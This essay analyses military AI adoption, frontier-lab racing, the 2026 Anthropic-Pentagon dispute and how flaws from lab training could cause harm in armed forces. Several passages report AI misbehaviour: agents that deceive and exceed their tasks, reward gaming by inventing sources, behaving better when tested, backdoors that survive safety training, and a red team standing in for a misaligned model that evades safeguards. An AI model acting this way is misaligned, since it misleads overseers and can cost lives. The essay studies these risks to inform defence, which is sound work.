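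Labs can reduce this risk by delaying work. Anthropic told Axios that it had postponed the first main stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Outsiders can't tell how much safer the delay made the model, but it came at the right time, before there was anything to steal.

Slow military adoption may help a little by limiting the number of copies of a model's weights that spies could target. A defence ministry that runs a model on its own networks may have to store a copy there. But spies could still target the original at the lab.

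### Testing against the clock

METR's account of its testing shows why careful evaluation is hard to speed up. To measure a new model's time horizon, METR staff first learn how it behaves on a small set of practice tasks. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, or about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but software breaks and some tasks need repair. Afterwards, several people review any runs in which the model may have cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and it measures what the model can do without testing whether it is misaligned.

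The faster AI improves, the more a lab gives up by waiting. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9% during two weeks of testing. They roughly triple during six months of testing, so a lab that tested for that long could release a model far behind the newest one, which might be a competitor's. This gives labs a reason to cut testing time or staff.

Labs seldom publish how long they test a model, so it is hard to say whether testing time has shrunk. Outside testing has struggled to keep up. In May 2026 METR warned that its time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had published no time horizon. METR has limited staff and does not try to cover every release, so these gaps are not evidence that the labs avoided scrutiny, but they do show that the public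 can get a model before an independent group has published even a basic measurement of it.

More time would not help if a lab used it badly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the report's staff survey for its small sample and overly coarse questions. It also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which METR now thinks is happening.

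METR was more positive about Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which is useful only if the company notices the crossing in time to act.

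Frontier labs show some signs of restraint. OpenAI says it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic says it may hold back even to its own disadvantage. Armed forces can't replace that restraint by adopting AI slowly, because the lab uses a model before releasing it and civilians can use it as soon as it comes out. If military testers found a fault a year after release, the developer could fix it in a later version, but the faulty model might already have been in use for a year.

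### Do laboratory findings overstate the danger?

Some critics think that tests make AI look more capable than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based time horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. From June to October, OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than forecast. Real research is messier than tests that a computer can grade, and METR itself has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

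Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will complete year-long projects on its own. AI could still have a large effect on research, because staff can give a model many short tasks and do the rest themselves. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't settle the matter, because METR also measured that progress with benchmarks. If benchmark gains overstate real ability, they also overstate how much faster real ability is growing.

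Agents have misbehaved in real use as well as in hacking tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception. These cases matter because a hacking test invites clever tricks, so a model that breaks the test's rules might still behave well in an office.

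A much larger collection supports the same conclusion. According to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, researchers reviewed more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims. The number of credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so greater public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The collection still can't show how often agents scheme, because people are more likely to share strange conversations, they can provoke strange answers, and more people may have been using agents by the end of the period.

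Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work. It would therefore be a mistake to discount every alarming result because it came from a laboratory, since the reassuring results came from laboratories too.

### Has fear of catastrophe made military AI less safe?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, think the focus on catastrophic AI has itself done harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race with China and of "speculative" existential risks to speed up military adoption. In their view, this has let AI into defence work under weaker safety standards than other critical systems have to meet.

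They call the change "safety revisionism". AI developers use terms from safety engineering, such as "red-teaming" and "safety case", but give them looser meanings. A safety engineer asks what a system is for, how it could hurt people in that use, and how much harm is acceptable, then looks for evidence that the system stays within that limit. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, which has no single use, and no legislature or regulator has settled how much harm from AI is acceptable.

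Khlaaf and West contrast this with Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and supported the use of atomic bombs against Japan. Starr knew what an arms race was like but still proposed a strict approach to nuclear power, with an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and leave elected institutions to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies now do both. Anthropic both chose its early-warning threshold and made the first judgement about whether its models had crossed it, which fits that complaint.

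The Pentagon's cuts to its testing office and Hegseth's tolerance of "imperfect alignment" support their warning about haste. But Hegseth's argument was about falling behind, not existential risk. Their case for blaming the arms race is therefore better supported than their case for blaming fear of catastrophe.

By late 2026, many of the people most afraid of a catastrophe wanted AI development to slow down. Some lab employees wanted to stop training new models, and in September Anthropic's alignment lead shared a warning that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". A government could still use the same fear to argue that it must deploy its own AI before a rival does. Khlaaf and West's objection is a strong reply to that argument, but it doesn't reduce the danger from unreleased models. METR's studies, which came after their paper, make the danger from labs harder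 to dismiss as speculation.

### Why no one knows the shares

Frontier development is concentrated in a few companies. Whether most of the risk comes from them is a separate question, which depends on numbers no one has.

Suppose that military AI kills 1,000 civilians every year, and that losing control of a lab's model would kill 100 million people. The table shows how the labs' share of expected deaths depends on the yearly chance of that catastrophe:

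| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year from labs | Labs' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 99% |

People who agree on how many deaths military AI has caused can still disagree about where the main danger lies. They can't settle the question by counting past AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Researchers have measured how often models cheat in certain tests, how well they do on software tasks and how fast their benchmark scores rise. To estimate the chance of a disaster from those results, researchers also have to judge what a model would attempt, what it could achieve and whether people would stop it.

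The military figure is also uncertain. No one can say how many of the deaths at the school in Minab were due to AI rather than the other failures behind the strike, and secrecy hides many other errors.

Experts rarely compare the two kinds of risk directly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a large group drawn mainly from Chinese companies and universities, ranks crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they already cause harm. It describes catastrophic risks as potentially far-reaching but poorly understood. It leaves out military AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor did, and METR studies labs rather than armies. The group found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, so even common harms may go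 uncounted.

Some deaths would also belong to both categories, because they would result from an army using AI with a flaw that arose in a lab. Preventing either the flaw or the military use might have saved those people, so there is no single correct way to divide the deaths between the categories.

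## Would frontier labs race less if armed forces bought less AI?

Slow military adoption could make frontier labs safer if they hurry partly to win military customers, but it probably wouldn't slow them much, because armed forces pay them far less than companies and investors do. The belief that AI will decide future wars may matter more, because it helps the labs win political support whether or not any army has bought their models.

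### What armed forces pay

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic and three other labs were worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 in its prospectus (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). In November it offered 980 million shares to the public at $83 each (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The same month, Xinhua reported that AI demand had helped raise quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, by 103 percent (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

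| Item | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Most the Pentagon may pay one lab under its 2025 contract | Life of the contract | $0.2 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Anthropic's share offering | November 2026, once | $81 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue | One quarter, reported November 2026 | $115.8 billion |

These amounts measure different things. The contract figure is a ceiling, so the department may pay less and may spread the payments over more than a year. Nvidia also sells chips to many companies that aren't frontier labs.

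A fairer comparison assumes that the Pentagon paid Anthropic the full $200 million within six months. That would have equalled about 17% of the company's $1.2 billion revenue in the first half of 2025, but only about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Military money could therefore have mattered to Anthropic when it signed the contract, but it would have mattered little a year later. It might still matter to a smaller lab.

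AI is also a small part of what the Pentagon buys. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put it at roughly 1% of the US defence budget, or more than $8 billion a year, and still saw no arms race in military spending on AI. The department's AI budget request was much lower, at about $1.8 billion for 2024, up from $800 million for 2021, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Scharre's estimate and the department's request probably count different things. Some of the largest contracts went to companies that aren't frontier labs, such as Palantir, which won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

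Private investors had good reasons to fund frontier models without military help. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, explained in March 2025 that each improvement in a language model also makes it a better commercial product, so companies can earn money on the way to more advanced AI. Nuclear weapons had no such market, and might not have existed without government money and direction. Leicht also thought current models were less useful to armies than to businesses, because making them reliable enough for combat would be harder.

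### Why rivals cut safety

Labs could still race because they fear what a rival would do with a lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses its safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

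A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. Now suppose one team considers lowering its safety by 0.01:

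1. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Since winning is worth 1 more than losing, the team gains 0.01.
2. If it wins, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. It wins half the time, so this costs it 0.005.
3. The gain is larger than the cost, so the team lowers its safety, and its rival does the same for the same reason.

As both teams cut safety, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The cuts stop when safety reaches 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. There, a team that cut another 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005, so neither team has a reason to go further.

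If *e* is only 0.5, winning is at the start worth 0.5 more than losing. The gain and the loss from the first cut would both be 0.005, so neither team makes it, and the chance of disaster is zero. For *n* teams that don't know anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With five teams instead of two, and *e* back at 1, it is 80%.

Lower enmity helps much less when teams know more about their capabilities. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

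| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Information about capabilities adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. Frontier labs test their own models and can test those their rivals release, so their situation is closer to the lower two rows, where halving enmity still leaves a large chance of disaster.

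The model shows which conditions make a race more dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts. It assumes one race with one winner, whereas real labs release models every few months and a lab that falls behind can catch up. It also leaves out governments, courts and customers, who might stop a lab from cutting back on safety even when doing so would benefit the lab.

### What slow armed forces could change

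Military buyers have little influence over µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends largely on the technology. Armed forces could affect the number of teams by keeping a struggling lab in business, but the money comparison suggests they seldom pay enough to do so.

Military purchases are more likely to affect enmity, meaning how much a lab fears a rival winning. A lab may fear this because it would lose customers and prestige, because it thinks the rival is careless, or because the rival's government might use the AI in war. Slow military adoption could ease only the fear of war.

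How much slow adoption would help depends on how much of the enmity is military. Suppose two developers in the no-information case have an enmity of 0.8, with 0.6 from commercial rivalry and 0.2 from fear of military use. If slow adoption halved the military part, enmity would fall to 0.7 and the chance of disaster would fall from 37.5% to about 29%. If 0.6 were military and 0.2 commercial, the same halving would cut enmity to 0.5 and the chance of disaster to zero. No one has measured these proportions for real labs.

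Military concerns probably play a small part in the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither expects a military attack from the other. They could play a large part in the race between American and Chinese developers. But Pentagon delays in adopting AI do nothing to reduce American developers' fear of the Chinese army's use of AI. The delays could reassure Chinese developers if they believed the delays would last, and the same condition applies to preventive attack.

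Slow adoption at the Pentagon could even make American labs race harder. Officials who share Horowitz's fear that China will adopt AI faster may decide that the United States needs a larger lead in building models to compensate, which would put more pressure on the labs.

### A lab that lost the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government tried to stop doing business with Anthropic, one of the leading labs, which gives a rough test of how much a lab depends on military customers. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit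 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither man cited any legal authority. Less than 24 hours later, the US military reportedly used Claude in its opening operations against Iran. Sullivan takes this as a sign of how deeply the military had already built the model into its work.

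The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first time an American company had been designated, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two federal courts, which eventually reached opposite conclusions.

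In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage, because days before the ban Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

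The federal appeals court in Washington was more willing to trust the Pentagon. In an earlier ruling, it had weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

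### What the company did next

Anthropic's executives warned that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in sales. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, they estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone was at risk. They also thought the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers who depend on the department.

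Anthropic still grew quickly. When the dispute began, it was on course for annual revenue of almost $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Its revenue in the first six months of the year was $16.3 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes costs such as paying staff in shares, rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, the first full quarter after the ban. Even if the lost military work had been worth $900 million over the whole year, that would be less than 6% of first-half revenue.

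Anthropic may have gained customers by refusing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprints part of an April order in which the appeals judges cited some evidence that the refusal had benefited the company financially. Amodei had told employees that the public and the media saw them as heroes and that the company's app was second in the App Store.

There is no sign that losing the Pentagon as a customer slowed Anthropic's development of new models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that period includes the whole dispute. Anthropic did withhold one powerful model, Mythos, from general release in April, but it did so because the model had found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software.

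Anthropic did not turn away from military work either. Amodei said it would supply the armed forces for as long as it was allowed to, and Anthropic offered its models to the department "at nominal cost" so that troops would not lose them in the middle of a war. At that price, immediate revenue was not the main reason for the offer. Anthropic may want influence over how the armed forces use AI, or the government's goodwill.

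### Why one case cannot settle the question

The ban changed which lab the Pentagon bought from without reducing what it wanted to buy. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. If every armed force bought less from every lab, the effect on racing might differ, because no lab would gain the business a rival lost.

Civilian demand was also rising so fast that it could have hidden a real loss, and no one can observe how fast Anthropic would have grown with the Pentagon as a customer. The publicity makes the comparison even harder, because a quiet fall in military orders would not have led people to download Anthropic's app.

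The government could have slowed Anthropic much more by cutting off the chips it needed to train and run its models than by withholding the Pentagon's money, which the company could replace. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), one of Anthropic's investors also sold it chips that it needed to survive, and Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have required that supplier to cut ties.

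Government orders might also make other labs more cautious about releasing models. During a later standoff between Anthropic and the administration, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order. But a lab that delays a release can still use the model internally, so this caution would not necessarily slow the race to build the next one.

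### Are armed forces careful customers?

Buying less could make labs less safe if armed forces would otherwise have insisted on safer products. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) compares four ways AI companies can earn money: selling to businesses, consumers or governments, or profiting indirectly by using their models internally. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be the more cautious buyers. Consumers often can't judge how safe a product is, and some of the harm falls on other people. Internal use is the hardest for outsiders to see. CNAS therefore wants governments to demand safe and secure AI when they buy it.

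On this view, a lab that loses military customers may depend more on buyers who check its models less carefully. Armies have good reasons to check, since a model that leaks secrets or misreads orders can get soldiers killed.

The Pentagon's behaviour in 2026 is evidence against expecting much from this. It used its position as a customer to demand fewer restrictions on use, and its AI strategy had already put speed ahead of caution. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions that the Pentagon wanted to remove. (The restrictions concerned how people used Claude, so the dispute says little about whether the Pentagon would accept a model that disobeyed its own users.)

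The Pentagon has limited influence in either direction because military sales are small. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies demanded better testing, Anthropic would have far more money at stake than in any contract with the Pentagon.

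### The promise of military power

The case for blaming military demand is stronger if the labs benefit mainly from the prospect that AI will bring military power. A company can use that prospect to ask for lighter regulation, cheap electricity or limits on foreign competitors, even if the army has barely started to use its products.

Leicht uses "securitisation" for the wider process in which control over a technology, or decisions about it, moves from civilian and commercial hands to national security officials. Aircraft carriers are highly securitised, energy production somewhat less, and the internet hardly at all. In early 2025, Leicht thought that AI was still mostly a civilian technology, but that influential people were bringing about its securitisation by predicting it. Once labs and prominent policy groups treat securitisation as inevitable, others present their own proposals in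 security terms to avoid being left out, and money and attention follow.

Several groups have something to gain. An established lab can build a close relationship with the government and set up security arrangements that a new company couldn't afford. Defence contractors can win work that lasts for years. Advocates of AI safety may find Republicans more willing to control a strategic weapon than to regulate a commercial product. Leicht accepts that some of them are honestly worried about security.

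Leicht expects securitisation to increase the danger from the labs. Secrecy would keep outside experts from checking what the models can do. Officials could take decisions about risk out of public debate, and competition between companies could become competition between armed forces, with more reason to take shortcuts. In the race model's terms, securitisation raises enmity. It would also be hard to undo once companies had contracts to protect and the Pentagon had another budget to defend.

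Some of Leicht's evidence, that the Pentagon had made no large public agreements with AI companies and had done little to adapt its command structure to AI, is now out of date. The Pentagon has since bought from several frontier labs and made rapid adoption its policy. That fits his warning, but the models also became much more useful in the meantime, so the predictions may not have caused the change. The Anthropic dispute also shows a risk that his account of the labs' incentives leaves out. The government may protect a lab that becomes important to national security, but it may also demand control.

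### How companies have used the China race

The *Transformer* article, by Yi-Ling Liu, gives more detail on how companies have used fear of China. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), a paper that Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu writes that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later decided that this was only a sales pitch.

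The same argument has served several purposes since then:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of the most powerful models before release, warned that it would help China take the lead.
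- In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its recommendations on AI policy. They mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it in support of faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules.

Chip policy followed similar reasoning. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a concern about China. Officials came to see helping American companies develop AGI and slowing China down as connected goals. The goal of slowing China led to the export controls of October 2022, which restricted its access to advanced chips.

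These cases show that companies used the argument, but not how much it changed policy. Legislators had other reasons to avoid strict regulation, including jobs and economic growth, and officials had their own worries about China. Companies also drew opposite policy conclusions from the race argument, so it did not simply serve whatever the industry wanted. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls because it feared what China might do with powerful AI, while Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips there, called the controls misguided.

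The evidence that China is racing towards AGI is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and its government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power to build it. Its stated priority is to spread useful applications through the economy. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, reports that critics think the "cold war" framing exaggerates Chinese capabilities and promotes commercial interests.

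The race model, however, depends on what developers and governments believe. In August 2026, Zuckerberg still called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An official who believes this has a reason to support the labs even if the Pentagon stops buying models.

Slower military adoption could eventually weaken the belief that the next model will decide a war. That belief would be harder to defend if armed forces had access to advanced models for ten years and gained little from them. In the short run, slow adoption could strengthen the belief, because companies can present it as proof that the country is falling behind. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a data company that was selling AI to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that the country quickest to integrate new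 technology into warfare would win.

### Calls to slow down

In 2026 many people in the AI industry asked for limits on the race. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the call.

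Amodei then set out a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a dangerous training run. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under this law a lab that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

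These proposals target developers, not armies. Labs now start using a model for research almost as soon as they finish it, and the waiting period would delay that.

A shared rule also addresses the problem in the race model more directly than lower military demand would. Each team in the model cuts safety to gain an advantage over rivals that don't. If the law held every lab to the same minimum, none could get ahead by going below it, however much it feared losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements of this kind for particularly dangerous races. An American law would not bind Chinese labs, though, so the employees' request for an international effort is important.

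David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Leicht similarly worries about established labs using security to keep out competitors. A large lab can afford inspections and months of testing more easily than a new one, so the rules could protect Anthropic's business. The rules could still make Anthropic's models safer, and lawmakers could reduce the advantage to large labs by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models.

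Military considerations could still decide whether such a law works. The officials who could block a training run would belong to a government that also wants the resulting model for its armed forces. If they thought a few months' lead would give China a decisive military advantage, they would be reluctant to block the run. They would have less reason to hesitate if they expected both countries' forces to need years to gain military strength from a better model.

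## Can a flaw that begins in a lab do harm through the armed forces?

A flaw in a frontier model can do harm through an armed force if the force adopts the model before anyone finds the flaw. Slow adoption can limit what a flawed model has access to, though it can't prevent the flaw. Pressure to loosen those limits grows as models improve. The Pentagon also showed in 2026, when it replaced Claude, that it can bring a new model into its main targeting system within months if its leaders insist.

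### From training to an air strike

Suppose a lab trains a model to write intelligence assessments and gives higher scores to those that look well supported. The model learns that a second source raises its score, so when it has only one, it sometimes invents another. In *Off Target*, CNAS warns that models trained to produce analysis may aim to appear rigorous. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 knowingly made up some facts and citations in tests based on realistic conversations.

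The invented source could lead to a mistaken strike in five steps:

1. The flaw arises in training. Friction has no effect here, because the lab finishes the model before the armed force buys it.
2. The model passes the lab's tests, since its reports look well sourced. Friction doesn't change the tests, although other customers may find the flaw while the force waits.
3. The model enters military networks. Slow approval postpones this step, but it stops the flaw only if someone compares the reports with their sources. Security certification doesn't require that.
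4. The model gains access to data, tools or weapons. If it can only summarise reports, it may mislead one analyst. If it can edit a target list, it may mislead everyone who uses the list.
5. The model adds a false second source to the file on a building, and a commander who requires two sources approves a strike. Human approval prevents the strike only if somebody opens the second source.

Friction helps most at the fourth step, because limits on access work even when nobody knows about the flaw. But a model can contribute to a strike without controlling a weapon, because people can act on its mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the department used Claude much like a chatbot and had not connected it to anything that could fire. Yet commanders were using Claude through Maven to help prioritise targets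 in Iran.

A more capable model won't necessarily fix the problem. CNAS points out that if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong things, more capability may only make it better at finding them. In the example, a more capable model might invent more convincing sources.

An army that skips a flawed model and waits for the next version may still get the same flaw. Labs use their current models to produce training data for the next ones and to help evaluate them. A misaligned model could pass on its tendencies to its successor or overlook the same fault when evaluating it.

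### Is misalignment likelier in military use?

CNAS thinks a flaw that begins in a lab may do harm through the armed forces, partly because war produces situations that were absent from a model's training. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Similarly, a planning model might learn to win battles without regard to escalation, and nobody would notice until a crisis in which winning and restraint conflicted. Enemies would also try to create situations that confuse the model.

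Military work also conflicts with how developers usually align models, which is to train them to be helpful, honest and harmless. An armed force needs a model to withhold secrets from people without clearance, help deceive an enemy and support the use of force, but only when authorised. That is harder to teach than a general rule against deception, and harder to monitor, because a lie told to the wrong person may look much like an authorised one.

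The last reason is more speculative. There is some evidence that stories about misaligned AI in training data make models more likely to behave in misaligned ways. Fiction often shows military AI turning on its operators, so CNAS suggests that a model might be more likely to do the same when used in a military role.

The evidence that tests can miss misalignment is stronger. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the model before it. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. If the trigger occurred only in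 war, years of peacetime testing could miss that behaviour.

Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from checking the military version of a model, and their tests of the public version may not apply to it. In February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

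None of these experiments compared the same model in military and civilian work. CNAS says there has been "only limited research" into whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely, so its claim is a reasonable hypothesis rather than a finding. The argument from unfamiliar conditions has the best support, since enemy jamming and camouflage already defeat systems that worked in tests. But military networks restrict a model's access more tightly than most offices do, so misalignment might cause less harm there even if it is more common.

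CNAS proposes having a red team play the part of a misaligned model. The team gets the permissions the model would have, such as reading email or opening code repositories, and tries to do damage without the safeguards catching it. This test doesn't depend on discovering the model's hidden aims. If the team succeeds, the force can reduce the model's access before deploying it. CNAS also warns buyers against simply rejecting models whose written reasoning shows bad intentions, because developers might respond by training models to hide those intentions.

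### Pressure to widen access

A stronger model can do more with extra access, so an armed force gives up more by restricting it. An intelligence model becomes more useful with more data, a planning model with a connection to command systems, and a hacking model with access to the open internet. CNAS therefore expects the pressure to relax restrictions to grow as models improve. A misaligned model also becomes more dangerous as it improves, so a force could remove these restrictions, its best protection, when it needs them most.

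The Pentagon is adopting AI, though unevenly. The War Department's May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, said that personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents through GenAI.mil in five months. In October the Pentagon launched a trial that lets AI help manage the classification of sensitive military information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A model that mislabelled documents could expose a secret or keep a warning from the people who needed it.

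Military users still face obstacles, however. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an official said in September that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents, connect it to other software or use it in an email inbox. This seems to contradict the Pentagon's figure, perhaps because the Pentagon counts simple custom assistants as agents or because not everyone has the same tools. The official paid for Claude at home and used it to do in 20 minutes what would have taken four hours on government systems. A user who sees that difference every day has a strong reason to ask for fewer restrictions.

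### One flaw in many commands

If many commands use the same model, one flaw can affect all of them at once. Suppose ten commands each use a different model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. The chance that at least one command is affected is about 40%, but the chance that all ten are is less than one in a trillion. If all ten use the same model, the chance of a fault falls to 5%, but any fault could affect all ten commands.

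The expected number of affected commands is the same in both cases, but a force can usually cope when one command loses a tool, because the other nine can help. It may not cope if every command loses the same tool on the first day of a war, or if they all receive the same false warning and take their agreement as confirmation.

CNAS recommends buying from at least two independent developers so that one model can check another. GenAI.mil now offers three companies' models to a workforce of three million, and the Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Those agreements may cover fewer than eight independent models, because the companies include Nvidia, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, which are best known for chips and cloud computing. heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that the Pentagon was getting OpenAI's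 models through Amazon's cloud.

Models from different labs may also share faults, because the labs train them in similar ways. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating did cheat. Two models with the same fault would be poor checks on each other, so the real risk lies somewhere between the two cases in the example.

A flaw might even spread to a rival's armed forces through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum (2026) argues that Chinese firms are using this method to erase the American lead on which the Pentagon depends. If a student copied its teacher's faults as well as its abilities, American and Chinese forces could end up using models with similar flaws. There is no public evidence that this has happened in a military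 system.

### Replacing Claude during a war

In late 2024, Claude became the first frontier model to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. In February 2026 it was still the only one available in classified systems, which made it a single point of failure. After the dispute over limits on Claude's use, Hegseth gave the department six months to replace it.

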